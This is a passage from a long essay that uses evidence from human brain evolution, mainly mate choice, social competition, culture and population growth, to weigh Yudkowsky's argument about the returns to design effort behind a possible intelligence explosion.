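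The two-parameter model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose two lineages receive design effort at the same steady rate, but one starts a unit ahead. When the leader has one unit of effort and the other has none, the lead in ability is 1. By the time they have 100 and 99 units, the lead has shrunk to 0.05 if ability grows as the square root of effort. It is still 1 if ability grows in proportion to effort, and it has widened to 199 if ability grows as the square of effort.

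But two lineages may not undergo the same amount of selection. If hominid brains received ten times as much selection as chimpanzee brains, even square-root returns would make hominids about three times as able, and the absolute gap would keep growing. Yudkowsky himself thinks selection on hominid brains became more intense. To the extent that he is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees partly reflects a difference in selection, and chimpanzees may never have been under strong selection for greater intelligence.

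*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* makes the related objection that differences between the brains of living species reflect their ways of life, not a shortage of time to evolve something more complex. Evolution enlarged the human brain largely by extending the fast growth of the fetal brain into infancy, which required changes in only a few regulators of gene activity. If larger brains evolve that easily, other species may lack them because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. The existence of only one intelligent species would then show that high intelligence is rarely a net advantage, regardless of the returns to design effort.

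We have also been the only kind of human for just a short time. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* dates the extinction of the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, to about 40,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis* lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, lived at the same time as Neanderthals and perhaps early *Homo sapiens*. Several kinds of human, including the large-brained Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, which is closer to the world Yudkowsky expects under diminishing returns.

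It is still weak evidence for such returns, because these species were close relatives. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* probably separated between 500,000 and 800,000 years ago, so they had shared a lineage for about nine-tenths of the time since the split from chimpanzees. They would have had similar brains under almost any returns curve. Their evolution after they separated is more informative. Early Neanderthals at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 400,000 years ago, had brains averaging 1,241 cubic centimetres, and some later ones reached 1,600 to 1,700. Brain size in a second lineage was therefore increasing along with ours until that lineage disappeared.

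Our species may have caused that disappearance by competing for food and territory, and it absorbed some Neanderthals by interbreeding. Researchers still debate how much climate and small Neanderthal populations contributed. If the leading species tends to displace its nearest rivals, a small advantage can leave it alone, with a wide gap between it and the nearest species it did not displace. Better venom doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't let a snake take over every habitat where other venomous animals live. Human dominance also rests on accumulated knowledge, so the gap between what humans and chimpanzees achieve overstates the gap between individual brains. The lack of living rivals is therefore compatible with increasing, constant or moderately diminishing returns.

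### The smallest gain selection can use

Yudkowsky argues that the advantage of each new mutation can't have fallen very far while brains kept evolving, and the equation for the rate of adaptation helps quantify this. The rate of fitness gain is proportional to the square of the advantage *s*, so a tenfold fall in *s* reduces the rate a hundredfold. In the illustrative population used earlier, about 272 mutations with a 1% advantage would succeed in the 1.7 million years after *Homo erectus* appeared, compared with about 27 if each had a 0.1% advantage.

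The supply of useful mutations would have to rise a hundredfold to make up for such a fall, and nothing suggests that this happened while brains were growing. A larger fall would stop progress altogether. With an effective population of 10,000, chance outweighs any advantage much below 0.01%, so selection would have effectively no influence on a mutation whose advantage fell a thousandfold, from 3% to 0.003%.

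The calculation assumes that each improvement begins as a single copy of a new mutation. But brain size depends on many genes, and selection can also enlarge the brain by making hundreds of existing variants slightly more common, without any of them spreading to everyone. For a while, this allows faster change than the equation predicts. Over hundreds of thousands of years, selection uses up the existing variants and further change depends on new mutations, so the limit matters again.

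Even a firm minimum for s does not give a minimum for cognitive returns, because the advantage of a brain mutation is roughly

s = g × v,

where g is the ability it adds and v is the reproductive advantage of each unit of ability. A rise in v, through mate choice for instance, can hide a fall in g.

A high g can also occur with a low v. A hunter who can already outwit deer may catch no more of them by becoming cleverer. In that case v falls close to zero and brains stop improving, even if mutations that would add a lot of ability are still common. Evolution responds only to the product of g and v, so we can't infer g from either continued growth or a halt.

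### The halt in brain growth

In Gingerich's data, the last period of increase in brain size ended about 10,000 years ago, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has probably been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent times. Diminishing returns would predict a halt, but so would increasing drawbacks to larger brains. The most familiar candidate is childbirth, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky doubts that this set a hard limit, because many people with larger than average heads were born without their mothers dying in labour, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

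He finds it plausible that the fitness returns on thinking have levelled off enough to reverse the Jevons effect, so that more efficient algorithms would lead to smaller brains that do the same work. A shrinking brain would then not necessarily mean falling intelligence.

Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept evidence that brains became smaller within the last 10,000 years, after reaching a very large size late in the ice age. Their model also produces a decrease, but it is only about 20 grams and begins roughly 180,000 years ago. They suggest that real brains might have shrunk partly because human-sized brains are slightly too large for the best reproductive success, but say this needs further analysis. ScienceAlert reports that some scientists link the shrinkage to climate change, and that the claim has met heavy criticism.

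In either case, 10,000 years is only about 345 human generations. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes more than twice that long to spread through a population of 100,000, so the recent halt is too short to show that evolution could not improve the brain further.

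## Mate choice and social competition as a possible feedback loop

The value of a cleverer brain depended partly on other hominids, who chose mates, formed alliances and competed for food. If those hominids became harder to impress and beat as they grew cleverer, hominid brains helped to set the strength of selection on brains. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the claim that human evolution contained no reinvestment loop.

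### Tyler's objection and the replies

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the 2008 debate, raised the challenge under Yudkowsky's post of 1 December on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky had complained about people who say that humanity is already improving itself, and Tyler answered that he was one of them. "Brainpower went into making new brains historically", he wrote, because hominids used their brains to choose their mates and so shaped the brains of the next generation. (He thought culture was an even more obvious loop.)

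In another thread he argued that minds must be among the causes of minds, because a future mother whose brain was removed at birth would never become a mother. Someone replied that the same is true of hearts, and nobody thinks hearts design anything. That reply refutes the thought experiment but not the point about mate choice, because a heart doesn't prefer one partner to another.

Ben Jones, another commenter, granted that hominids might well have preferred intelligent partners and that some kind of loop was possible, but he said its multiplication factor, k, was "definitely" below one. He compared the loop to a species of bird in Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, in which females came to prefer large tails and males ended up barely able to fly. Jones gave no estimate of k, and the bird example shows only that a trait's drawbacks eventually stop such a loop, which could have been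 strong before then.

In a further reply, a commenter argued that an ancestral woman could choose only among the men available to her, who differed slightly from the previous generation. She could nudge evolution, but she couldn't use her insight to make a much better mate. The commenter added that ancestral women weren't choosing for intelligence alone. A preference for men who are funny, or who seem faithful, selects for being funny or seeming faithful. Tyler accepted that mutations in the germ line had been "effectively undirected", so the remaining dispute was over how much mate choice could achieve without control over mutation.

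### Fisher's runaway and the mind as an ornament

The biologist Ronald Fisher described in 1930 how mate choice can reinforce itself. If some females prefer males with a certain trait, and both the preference and the trait are partly heritable, their offspring tend to inherit genes for both, so the two sets of genes become associated. When sons with the trait attract more mates, genes for the preference spread too. The stronger preference then gives the trait a bigger advantage in the next generation. Biologists neglected the idea for fifty years, until mathematical models in the early 1980s showed that it could work.

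The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed in 1993 that this process had tripled the size of the hominid brain, with creative intelligence as the favoured trait. He explains why he gave up that version in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, a summary of his 2000 book. If females had chosen and males had displayed, men should be far more intelligent than women, as peacocks are far more ornamented than peahens. But men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres larger after correction for body size, and Miller reports no sex difference in general intelligence.

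He replaced it with a theory in which both sexes choose and display. Brain growth depends on about half of all human genes, so a mind that works well is a sign that a person carries few harmful mutations. People who chose witty or inventive partners would have had healthier children on average. On this theory, much of what the brain does in courtship is valuable because it uses a lot of resources and is hard to fake.

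Miller's theory offers another explanation for why only one species became so intelligent. Sexual selection is very sensitive to starting conditions and tends to give one species extravagant traits that its close relatives lack. If the theory is right, a wide gap between humans and chimpanzees would be unsurprising, whatever the returns to design effort.

Neither version automatically produces Tyler's loop. In Fisher's process, the preference for a trait grows along with the trait, and peahens' preference for long tails can strengthen without peahens becoming any cleverer. For intelligence to feed back on its own evolution, clever choosers have to select more effectively than dull ones. Charles Darwin thought that animals with more complex brains could discriminate better between mates, so sexual selection would become more powerful as minds developed.

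There is little comparative evidence. Schillaci (2006), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates*, found that primate species with more intense male competition for mates had smaller brains for their body size, and that monogamous species had the largest relative brains. This counts against the idea that males fighting over females drove brain growth. It fits Miller's idea of mutual mate choice better, but monogamous primates may differ from others in many ways besides how they choose mates.

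### How far better judgement can go

Darwin's suggestion can be put into numbers with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict the result of selection:

R = h² · S

R is the change in the trait's population average from one generation to the next. S is how far the parents' average exceeds the population's, weighting each parent by number of offspring. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents reliably pass on.

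Nobody can see a potential mate's intelligence directly, so choosers have to judge it from conversation, jokes or skill with tools. Let D be how far the chosen mates exceed the average in *judged* intelligence, and let r be the accuracy of the judgement, meaning the correlation between judged and actual intelligence. The chosen mates then exceed the average in actual intelligence by only r times D, and the response is

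R = h² · r · D.

For illustration, let h² be 0.5 and D be 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose the typical error of judgement starts at twice the standard deviation of intelligence and halves each time the choosers' ability doubles. The last column converts each increase in the response into the feedback strength b defined in the two-parameter model.

| Choosers' ability | Accuracy (r) | Response per generation (standard deviations) | Increase over previous row | Feedback strength (b) |
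|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 58% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 26% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.097 | 8% | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 2% | 0.03 |

The feedback is fairly strong at first, but it fades because accuracy cannot exceed 1, which caps the response at 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Even if choosers could barely judge intelligence at first, b would start just below 1 on these assumptions. With constant returns to design effort, growth would therefore always be slower than exponential, which agrees with Jones's guess about k. If errors shrank faster than ability grew, b could exceed 1 for a while, but the limit on accuracy would eventually bring it back below 1.

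The ceiling also limits how much this loop could have distorted the fossil record. Given current dates, selection would have to have become about 13 times as strong after *Homo erectus* to hide a tenfold rise in the difficulty of each step. Better judgement alone could have produced that increase only if its average accuracy before then was below 0.08, which is little better than guessing.

Fisher's process can also raise D, the strength of the preference, and D can exceed 1. If only the tenth of people judged most intelligent had children, D would be about 1.75, nearly nine times the value in the example. Few human mating systems are that unequal, and a strong preference is a disadvantage when it means passing over partners who are healthier or better at finding food. Still, a species that began to prefer intelligent mates could have increased selection on intelligence by more than a species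 that only got better at judging it.

The equation also implies that the recorded increase in brain size required very little selection. Brain volume has a standard deviation of about a tenth of the average in living people. If choosers had been judging brain size itself, a response of 0.045 standard deviations per generation would have tripled it in about 245 generations, or roughly 7,000 years. The actual increase took more than three million years. Either a preference of this strength was rare or short-lived, or the disadvantages of large brains cancelled most of its effect, or selection soon used up the available variation and further growth depended on new mutations. In the last case, a stronger preference would not have sped up growth much.

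### The social arms race

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with one another, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later developed the idea under the name "Machiavellian intelligence". As *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* summarises it, primates live among rivals who try to steal their food and mates, so they benefit from deceiving others and seeing through deception. Deception is indeed more frequent in primate species with a relatively larger neocortex. The same review objects that the theory does not explain why any animal would stay in a close-knit group whose other members exploit it.

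The biologist Richard Alexander turned this into a theory of runaway growth. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* describes the process he proposed as an arms race in "social cleverness", which includes language, social skill and the ability to build coalitions. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed the theory in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. They argued that once hominids had enough control over their environment, predators and hunger became less of a threat, and other hominids became the main obstacle to having more children.

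As hominids become cleverer, prey such as deer stay much the same, but rival hominids become cleverer too, so more intelligence still helps in competing with them. This arms race can keep selection for intelligence going long after ordinary problems would have stopped rewarding it.

But social competition can sustain selection for intelligence without strengthening it. If the outcome of a contest depends on how much cleverer one rival is than the other, making everyone cleverer by the same amount doesn't change who wins. The next improvement then brings the same reward as the last, so b is zero. Selection grows stronger only if a larger share of reproductive success comes to depend on contests decided by intelligence, as Alexander supposed it did. That share, like accuracy, can't exceed 100%.

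*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates a feedback loop of this kind. Males in the model compete for mates using strategies that they invent or learn from others, and genes control how well their brains learn and how many strategies they can hold. At first, large brains bring little benefit because there is almost nothing to learn. After 5,000 to 20,000 generations, enough strategies are circulating for large brains to be useful, and learning ability, brain capacity and the number of strategies all rise together. Growth stops when the disadvantages of a larger brain catch up with its benefits. This joint rise is a feedback loop, although part of it runs through shared ideas, and it ends without any change in how mutations arise.

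Fossils offer some support for the social competition theory. Khan's *The evolution of human intelligence* reports a study by Geary that found brain size increased most in places with larger populations. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* likewise notes that hominid skull size is much more closely associated with population density than with climate or parasites. Larger populations probably meant more competition, but cleverer hominids could also have fed more people, so greater intelligence may have caused the larger populations instead. In Newswise's *Human brains evolved for social competition*, Ward said that the tests available in 2005 supported the theory better than its rivals but were not comprehensive.

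### Estimating the share of competition

Correlations can't separate these causes, so González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. It is the forerunner of the model in which brains grow as a by-product of selection on fertility. As in that model, each simulated female uses learned skills to get food. She meets four kinds of challenge:

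- ecological challenges, which she faces alone against nature;
- cooperative challenges, which she and a partner face together against nature;
- competition against another individual;
- competition in which she and a partner face another pair.

The researchers fixed the energy needs of tissue, mostly from measurements, and tried every mix of challenges to see which produced human proportions. The best mix was about 60% ecological, 30% cooperative, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with a measured average of 1.31 for women. The best mix for Neanderthals was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative, with no competition.

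In the model, cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of growing their own. Competition between individuals could make brains larger than ours, but it left bodies too small. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary published alongside the study, McElreath (2018) explains why competition brings little benefit in the model. Unlike nature, competitors become more skilled when an individual does, so her extra skill brings in little extra food.

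Some of the simulated populations entered arms races, but none led to a large, stable brain size. In some cases brain size rose and fell in cycles. In others it collapsed, because food became so hard to win from large-brained rivals that females did better by growing almost no brain or body and reproducing early. If real brains had similar drawbacks, the loop Alexander described would have tended to destroy itself.

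That result is not strong evidence against a social feedback loop, because the model leaves out much of what the social theories propose. All the competition in it is over food. The population contains only females, who in González-Forero's later version reproduce by cloning, so nobody chooses a mate and the model has no bearing on Miller's theory. The mix of challenges also stays fixed within each simulation, whereas Alexander argues that contests of wits became more common as hominids became cleverer.

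The percentages are poorly constrained because the researchers could adjust three independent shares to match only two numbers for each species. The timing of human growth and maturation is a better test. The model predicts it well, though the researchers had tuned several other parameters by hand to fit growth data. McElreath notes that some results depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success.

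When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles returned to the model in 2025, they knew of no data on how hominids divided their time between the four kinds of challenge. They also noticed that the model predicts early hominids got most of their food cooperatively and later ones got most of it alone, which seems to conflict with how variable cooperative feeding is among chimpanzees.

Studies of living primates tend to give ecology a larger role than social life, without ruling out the latter. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between brain size and ecological factors, especially diet, and some evidence for sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that both factors matter. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* used the distance a species travels each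 day as a proxy for how hard it is to find food, and population density as a proxy for social complexity. Distance clearly predicted whole-brain size and density predicted it only weakly, but the two mattered about equally for the size of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain.

So social life probably contributed to selection on primate brains. None of these studies shows that its contribution grew *because* brains improved, which a feedback loop requires. To show that, researchers would need to know how strongly intelligence affected reproduction at several points in hominid history, and they can't measure that in living species.

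### Choosing and designing

Mate choice and social competition affect the strength of selection by changing which existing variants succeed and by how much. A mind that redesigns itself could also improve the search by coming up with better variants to try. This difference determines how much we can learn about an intelligence explosion from Tyler's loop.

Even a chooser with perfect judgement can only pick from the candidates available. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten candidates will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the one before. Over many generations, selection can move a population far beyond its original range, as dog breeders have shown, but a breeder whose judgement improves still has to wait for the same random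 mutations.

Jones thought this would change once people understood what the brain's genes do and could switch them on and off. Even a 5% gain in insight per generation, he thought, would then compound exponentially. Answering a similar question in the December thread, Yudkowsky expected slow returns from people redesigning their own children's brains, because we understand so little about how genes affect the brain and each round would take eighteen years. He added that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would still change society enormously. Both were describing people who propose the genetic changes themselves, which no hominid choosing a mate could do.

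The two-parameter model counts feedback from either mate choice or social competition in b, so Tyler was right that b need not have been zero. But once choosers judge perfectly and intelligence decides every contest, further gains in intelligence no longer strengthen selection. A designer who has reached that point can still think of better designs, so b can last longer in design than in selection. Design may have its own limits, but we can't infer them from the limits on mate choice.

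Yudkowsky's separation therefore still holds as a claim about the kind of loop hominids lacked, but it is less reliable as a way of measuring returns. A loop too weak or too brief to cause an explosion could still have doubled or tripled the strength of selection, and we can't distinguish that from better returns using fossils and their dates.

### Inflated fitness prizes

Yudkowsky concedes part of this in his 2013 report. In runaway sexual selection, everyone wants to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer than the rest, so a small cognitive advantage can bring a very large reproductive one. He says that the more this happened, the less of the advantage we should expect to carry over to a machine. A machine working out how proteins fold gets no disproportionate reward for being slightly better than its rivals.

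Such a prize can maintain a mutation's advantage as the ability it adds falls, but the pace of growth in the record is harder to explain this way. Suppose a typical successful mutation at first adds 1% to ability and brings 1% more children. If later mutations each add a tenth as much ability, ten times as many must succeed for ability to keep growing at the same rate. With the same population and supply of mutations, each would need ten times the advantage, so a 0.1% gain in ability would have to bring 10% more children. Someone 1% cleverer than their rivals would then have about 2.6 times as many children. It is hard to believe that hominids could detect such small differences, let alone reward them so heavily for hundreds of thousands of years.

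Milder cases are easy to believe. If the contribution of each mutation halved, its reproductive advantage would have to double to keep ability growing at the same rate. A person who was 1% cleverer would then need about 4% more children, where 1% had been enough before. Ordinary competition for mates and status might have produced a change of that size. Larger reproductive rewards for ability can therefore conceal a moderate fall in returns, but concealing a tenfold fall would require an extraordinary mating system.

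This calculation uses brain size as a guide to ability, and Miller's theory gives a reason to doubt that guide. If large brains were partly ornaments, valued because only healthy people could grow and maintain them, selection could have kept enlarging them after the extra tissue had stopped adding much useful intelligence. The steady growth of the skull would then reflect hominids' mate preferences as well as their intelligence.

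## Culture and population growth as a possible feedback loop

Tim Tyler thought culture was an even clearer feedback loop than mate choice. Hominids used their brains to make tools, control fire and teach their young, and these skills changed which brains natural selection favored. The skills also kept more people alive, and every extra child was another chance for a useful mutation. In the equation for the rate of adaptation, the first effect would raise s, the advantage of each improvement, and the second would raise N, the size of the population.

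### How learning can speed up genetic change

The biochemist Allan Wilson proposed in the 1980s that clever animals evolve faster because of what they learn. As Markov and Markov (2020) explain in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, clever animals invent useful habits more often and pass them on more reliably, and each new tradition exposes the animals to new selection pressures. For example, when British tits learned to peck through the caps of milk bottles and drink the cream, any inherited trait that made a bird better at this became useful. Wilson called the process behavioural drive, and researchers now mostly call it cultural drive.

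Behavioural drive can create selection on any trait, so it does not necessarily make animals cleverer. The best-known human example is milk digestion. Most adults digest milk sugar poorly unless they carry a gene variant that keeps the enzyme lactase active after childhood. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), notes that selection never favoured these variants in cultures where dairy animals were unimportant. This is gene–culture coevolution, in which learned traditions alter selection on genes and the genes in turn alter which traditions people can learn or use. Here it helped some people digest milk without improving their ability to invent new traditions.

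Intelligence can feed back on itself only if the traditions reward learning. In the loop Markov and Markov describe, better learners turn more inventions into lasting traditions. These give each child more to learn, which increases a good learner's advantage over a poor one, so selection favours still better learners.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes this feedback loop in detail for humans in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people without the know-how passed down to them would not be much more intelligent than other apes. In his account, cooking, hunting methods and special tools made it worthwhile to grow a large brain that was good at learning, and larger-brained people added to the know-how. Other species never entered this loop, Henrich argues, because a large brain is worth growing only if there is plenty to learn, and there is little to learn until animals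 have brains large enough to build up a stock of skills.

His answer, which he admits is speculative, is that living on the ground got our ancestors started. It freed their hands for tools, and it made abandoned tools easier to find and other individuals easier to watch. Predators forced them into larger groups, where more individuals were experimenting and imitating. In large groups some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival. Children then grew up among more relatives, who could teach them and help feed them while their large brains slowly developed.

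### When brains and culture take off together

Henrich also co-wrote *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which simulates this loop. The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, all with small brains and no knowledge. An individual's knowledge can never exceed its brain size. Large brains raise the risk of dying before reproducing. Without knowledge, that risk is 25% for an individual with a brain of size 50 and 100% for one with a brain of size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk, and groups that know more can support more members.

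Each young individual either learns alone or copies its parent. It may then go through a second round of learning, in which it can copy other adults. Genes control brain size, the tendency to copy, the tendency to copy adults other than the parent, and skill at picking the best-informed adult. The researchers ran each simulation for 200,000 generations, which they equate with five to six million years.

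In most runs, the animals ended up learning mainly by themselves. In a few, brains, knowledge and group size rose together until the average individual knew things it could hardly have discovered alone. (The researchers' threshold was a chance below 0.1%.) Four conditions made this more likely:

- **Accurate copying.** If the population started with individuals that learned alone, copying had to be almost perfect. If copying was already common, an accuracy above about 85% was enough.
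- **Small differences in breeding success.** When the best-informed individuals had far more children than the rest, brains grew quickly at first, but the population lost the variation it needed to become good at copying, and it often died out. Take-off was also less likely when knowledge made no difference to the number of children.
- **Inventive ancestors.** Copying is useless when nobody knows anything. But if individuals learned too well alone, they had little reason to copy.
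- **An environment that rewarded knowledge.** A little knowledge had to save enough lives to pay for the brain that held it.

A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose each generation discovers an amount of knowledge g and keeps a fraction r of what the previous generation knew. The stock of knowledge then settles at

g / (1 − r).

If people keep 85% of what their parents knew, the stock of knowledge levels off at 6.7 times what one generation can discover. If they keep 99%, it levels off at 100 times that amount. Small improvements in teaching or imitation therefore make a large difference once copying is good.

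The condition on breeding success conflicts with the loop Geoffrey Miller proposed. Mate choice is most powerful when a few admired individuals have most of the children, and in the model this prevents a cultural take-off. Hominids might have gone through one loop and then the other, but it is hard to see how both could have been strong at once.

Markov and Markov built a similar simulation with groups that compete for food. Runaway growth was more likely when some learned skills helped the individual and others helped the group, and it was faster when culture also increased population or lengthened life. They consider a feedback loop almost inevitable because hominid brains kept growing for so long despite the disadvantages of a large brain. That inference is too strong, because an outside pressure or constant returns to steady selection could also have kept brains growing.

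These models show that the loop could work, though only under demanding conditions. They are less useful for deciding whether it happened. Brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72 among the simulated species that relied on copying, and the correlation in real primates is about 0.48 to 0.61. But other theories of social intelligence also predict this correlation. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* notes that most tests of cultural drive compare living species in this way.

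Even in a simulation run that takes off, natural selection does not get better at designing brains. In the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, mutations arise with a fixed probability and are as likely to shrink a brain as to enlarge it, however much the animals know. Culture only increases the advantage of a better brain, so more of the useful mutations survive and they spread faster. The effect has limits, because the burden of a brain in the model rises with the square of its size, and a species that loses knowledge or copies less accurately evolves smaller brains again. Longer childhoods give the young more time to learn, but they also lengthen generations.

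### The stone tools hardly changed

The archaeological record is the main difficulty for a steady cultural loop. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* points out that new kinds of stone tool appeared only at intervals of hundreds of thousands of years, or even a million, with little refinement in between. Larger-brained species kept using the old tools. If growing knowledge was driving brain growth, the record should show more signs that knowledge was growing.

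Most of what hominids knew, such as which plants to eat, how to work wood and how to track animals, would have left no trace, so the tools do not rule out the loop. But they make it hard to claim that culture grew steadily along with brains, and an argument that relies on skills that left no trace cannot be checked.

The same article argues that the climate of the ice ages changed too often for selection to keep pushing in one direction. This objection is weaker, since frequent change could have favoured animals that learned quickly. The article proposes instead that tools let hominids spread into marginal places, and that bad climates then split them into small, isolated populations in which new traits could become established quickly. Small populations do change quickly, but much of the change is due to chance. They also produce fewer useful mutations, so this account is nearly the reverse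 of the argument that population growth sped up human evolution.

### More people, more mutations

Ronald Fisher argued in 1930 that a large population has an advantage when useful mutations are extremely rare. Pesticide resistance in flies is an example. According to Hawks's *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, flies given low doses of pesticide in a laboratory tend to evolve patchy resistance through slight changes in many genes. When farmers spray a large area, a single mutation that gives almost complete resistance sometimes appears. Perhaps one fly in a billion has this mutation, so a laboratory population would never produce it.

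The human population has grown more than a hundredfold since our ancestors were all hunter-gatherers. In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007) looked for the effect of this growth in the DNA of living people with northern European, West African and East Asian ancestry. A new variant begins on one chromosome, surrounded by that chromosome's other variants, and in each generation recombination may separate it from these neighbours. If a variant is common but still has the same neighbours over a long stretch of DNA, it must have spread quickly, which suggests selection. The length of the stretch gives a rough age for the variant.

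The researchers found between about 2,300 and 3,000 such variants in each of the three groups. Many were around 10,000 years old and far fewer were 40,000 years old. That pattern alone doesn't show an acceleration, because the method detects only variants with frequencies between about 22% and 78%. Older variants under strong selection would already have become too common to detect.

Hawks puts the recent rate at about one adaptive change every two years. If the rate had always been that high, humans and chimpanzees, which have been evolving separately for about six million years each, should differ by about six million adaptive changes. Their proteins differ at only about 40,000 places, and perhaps a third of those differences are due to selection. Even after allowing for useful changes outside the genes that code for proteins, Hawks concluded that the recent rate was about 100 times the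 long-term one. A constant high rate would also have left people with less than a tenth of their actual genetic diversity, because a variant that spreads quickly carries neighbouring DNA with it and replaces other versions of that stretch.

In a University of Wisconsin news release, Mattmiller (2007) reported the result as a hundredfold acceleration over the past 5,000 years. Hawks and colleagues attributed it to larger populations and to the new diets, diseases and settlements that came with farming. Larger populations produce more mutations, and changed environments make more of them useful.

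The hundredfold figure is much less secure than the claim that selection sped up. Hawks now says that the 2007 team knew little about how past migrations and mixing had affected the stretches of linked DNA, and that this might have inflated their count. They also couldn't detect selection on old variants, which would have lowered the count. At the time, he was not sure that their estimate of total selection was right to within a factor of ten.

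The role of new mutations is also uncertain. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* (Schrider and Kern, 2017) examined six populations and found that the great majority of recent human adaptation used variants that people already carried. Such adaptation does not have to wait for a new mutation, so a larger supply of mutations speeds it up less.

### What ancient DNA adds

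Ancient DNA lets researchers track how common genetic variants were over time, whereas the 2007 study had to infer this from living people. The number of variants that a single study of western Eurasia could confidently identify as under selection rose only from 12 in 2015 to 21 in 2024. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) identified 479.

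They used DNA from 15,836 ancient people, spanning 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern ones. For each variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common it was, after allowing for how closely those people were related, since a variant can become common simply because its carriers migrate. Of 38 variants outside the main immune region of the genome that earlier studies had identified as selected, 20 failed the new test, mostly because those studies had not fully allowed for the mixing of populations. The typical selected variant had an advantage of 0.86%, and they estimate that there were more than 3,800 separate cases of selection.

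Hawks regards this as confirmation of the 2007 work, and it does support the claim that recent selection was widespread. In a smaller study of about 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia, the same laboratory found 40 selected variants and a similar pattern. But only about a third of the variants in the western study were new mutations, so the larger supply of mutations can directly explain only a minority of the changes. The western study also does not measure the rate over millions of years, which would be necessary to test the hundredfold figure.

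The results on cognition are mixed. Akbari and colleagues added up the effects of many genetic variants and found that combinations that today predict higher intelligence-test scores, higher household income and more years of schooling became more common over the past 10,000 years. However, the strongly selected variants disproportionately affected blood and immune traits, and the researchers detected no such excess for behavioural, mental or neurological traits.

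The two findings are compatible if selection slightly changed the frequency of a very large number of variants. But the rise in the scores does not show that people became more intelligent. Researchers estimate the variants' effects from people in modern industrial societies, whereas most people in the Bronze Age had no schooling. Hawks adds that a variant often predicts a trait only because it sits near the variant that affects it, and these associations can differ in ancient populations. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, it is still unclear why each variant was an advantage in prehistory.

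These studies cover a period after human brains had stopped growing. The Debrief quotes David Reich, who leads the laboratory, as calling the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, but ancient DNA can't be used to study it. The best evidence for a population effect therefore comes from a time when evolution was changing immunity and diet, and we can learn little from it about how fast evolution was improving brains earlier.

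### Why adaptation lags behind population

If the rate of adaptation had always risen in proportion to population, population growth could have made the fossil evidence badly misleading. By Robin Hanson's figures, the human population doubled every 225,000 years from about two million years ago, so after a million years it would have been more than 20 times as large. If useful brain mutations had also become 20 times as frequent, returns to design effort must have fallen steeply for brain growth to look as steady as it does.

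Genetic evidence counts against such a large effect. The relevant measure, effective population size, was only around 10,000 for human ancestors over the long term. That figure depends most on the periods when numbers were low, so the effective population could still have doubled or tripled for part of the time. An increase of that size would matter because, on current fossil dates, a 2.2-fold rise in effort after *Homo erectus* is enough to reconcile the two intervals with square-root returns.

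Adaptation can also lag behind even when the effective population does grow:

- **Useful mutations may run out.** A species that has lived in the same conditions for a long time is already well suited to them. Hawks thinks this is why very numerous species don't always evolve quickly.
- **Spreading takes time.** In a population of four million, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 1,000 generations, or 29,000 years, to reach everyone. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* stresses how slowly a rare new variant gets started, and notes that mixing between populations can speed this up by introducing variants that are already common elsewhere.
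- **Harmful mutations get in the way.** Chun and Fay (2011), in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, explain that a useful mutation can spread more slowly if it sits close to a harmful one on the same chromosome.

Population growth produces more mutations in each generation. As the flies show, this can lead to better solutions that would never arise in a small population. But each mutation is as random as before. Hawks compares a hundredfold increase in population to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets. The buyer will win more often but is no better at choosing numbers.

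Some of this feedback also does not depend on intelligence. Herders who could digest milk had more surviving children, so their populations grew and produced more mutations. A similar loop could occur in any species whose adaptations increase its numbers.

### Culture as the source of the human advantage

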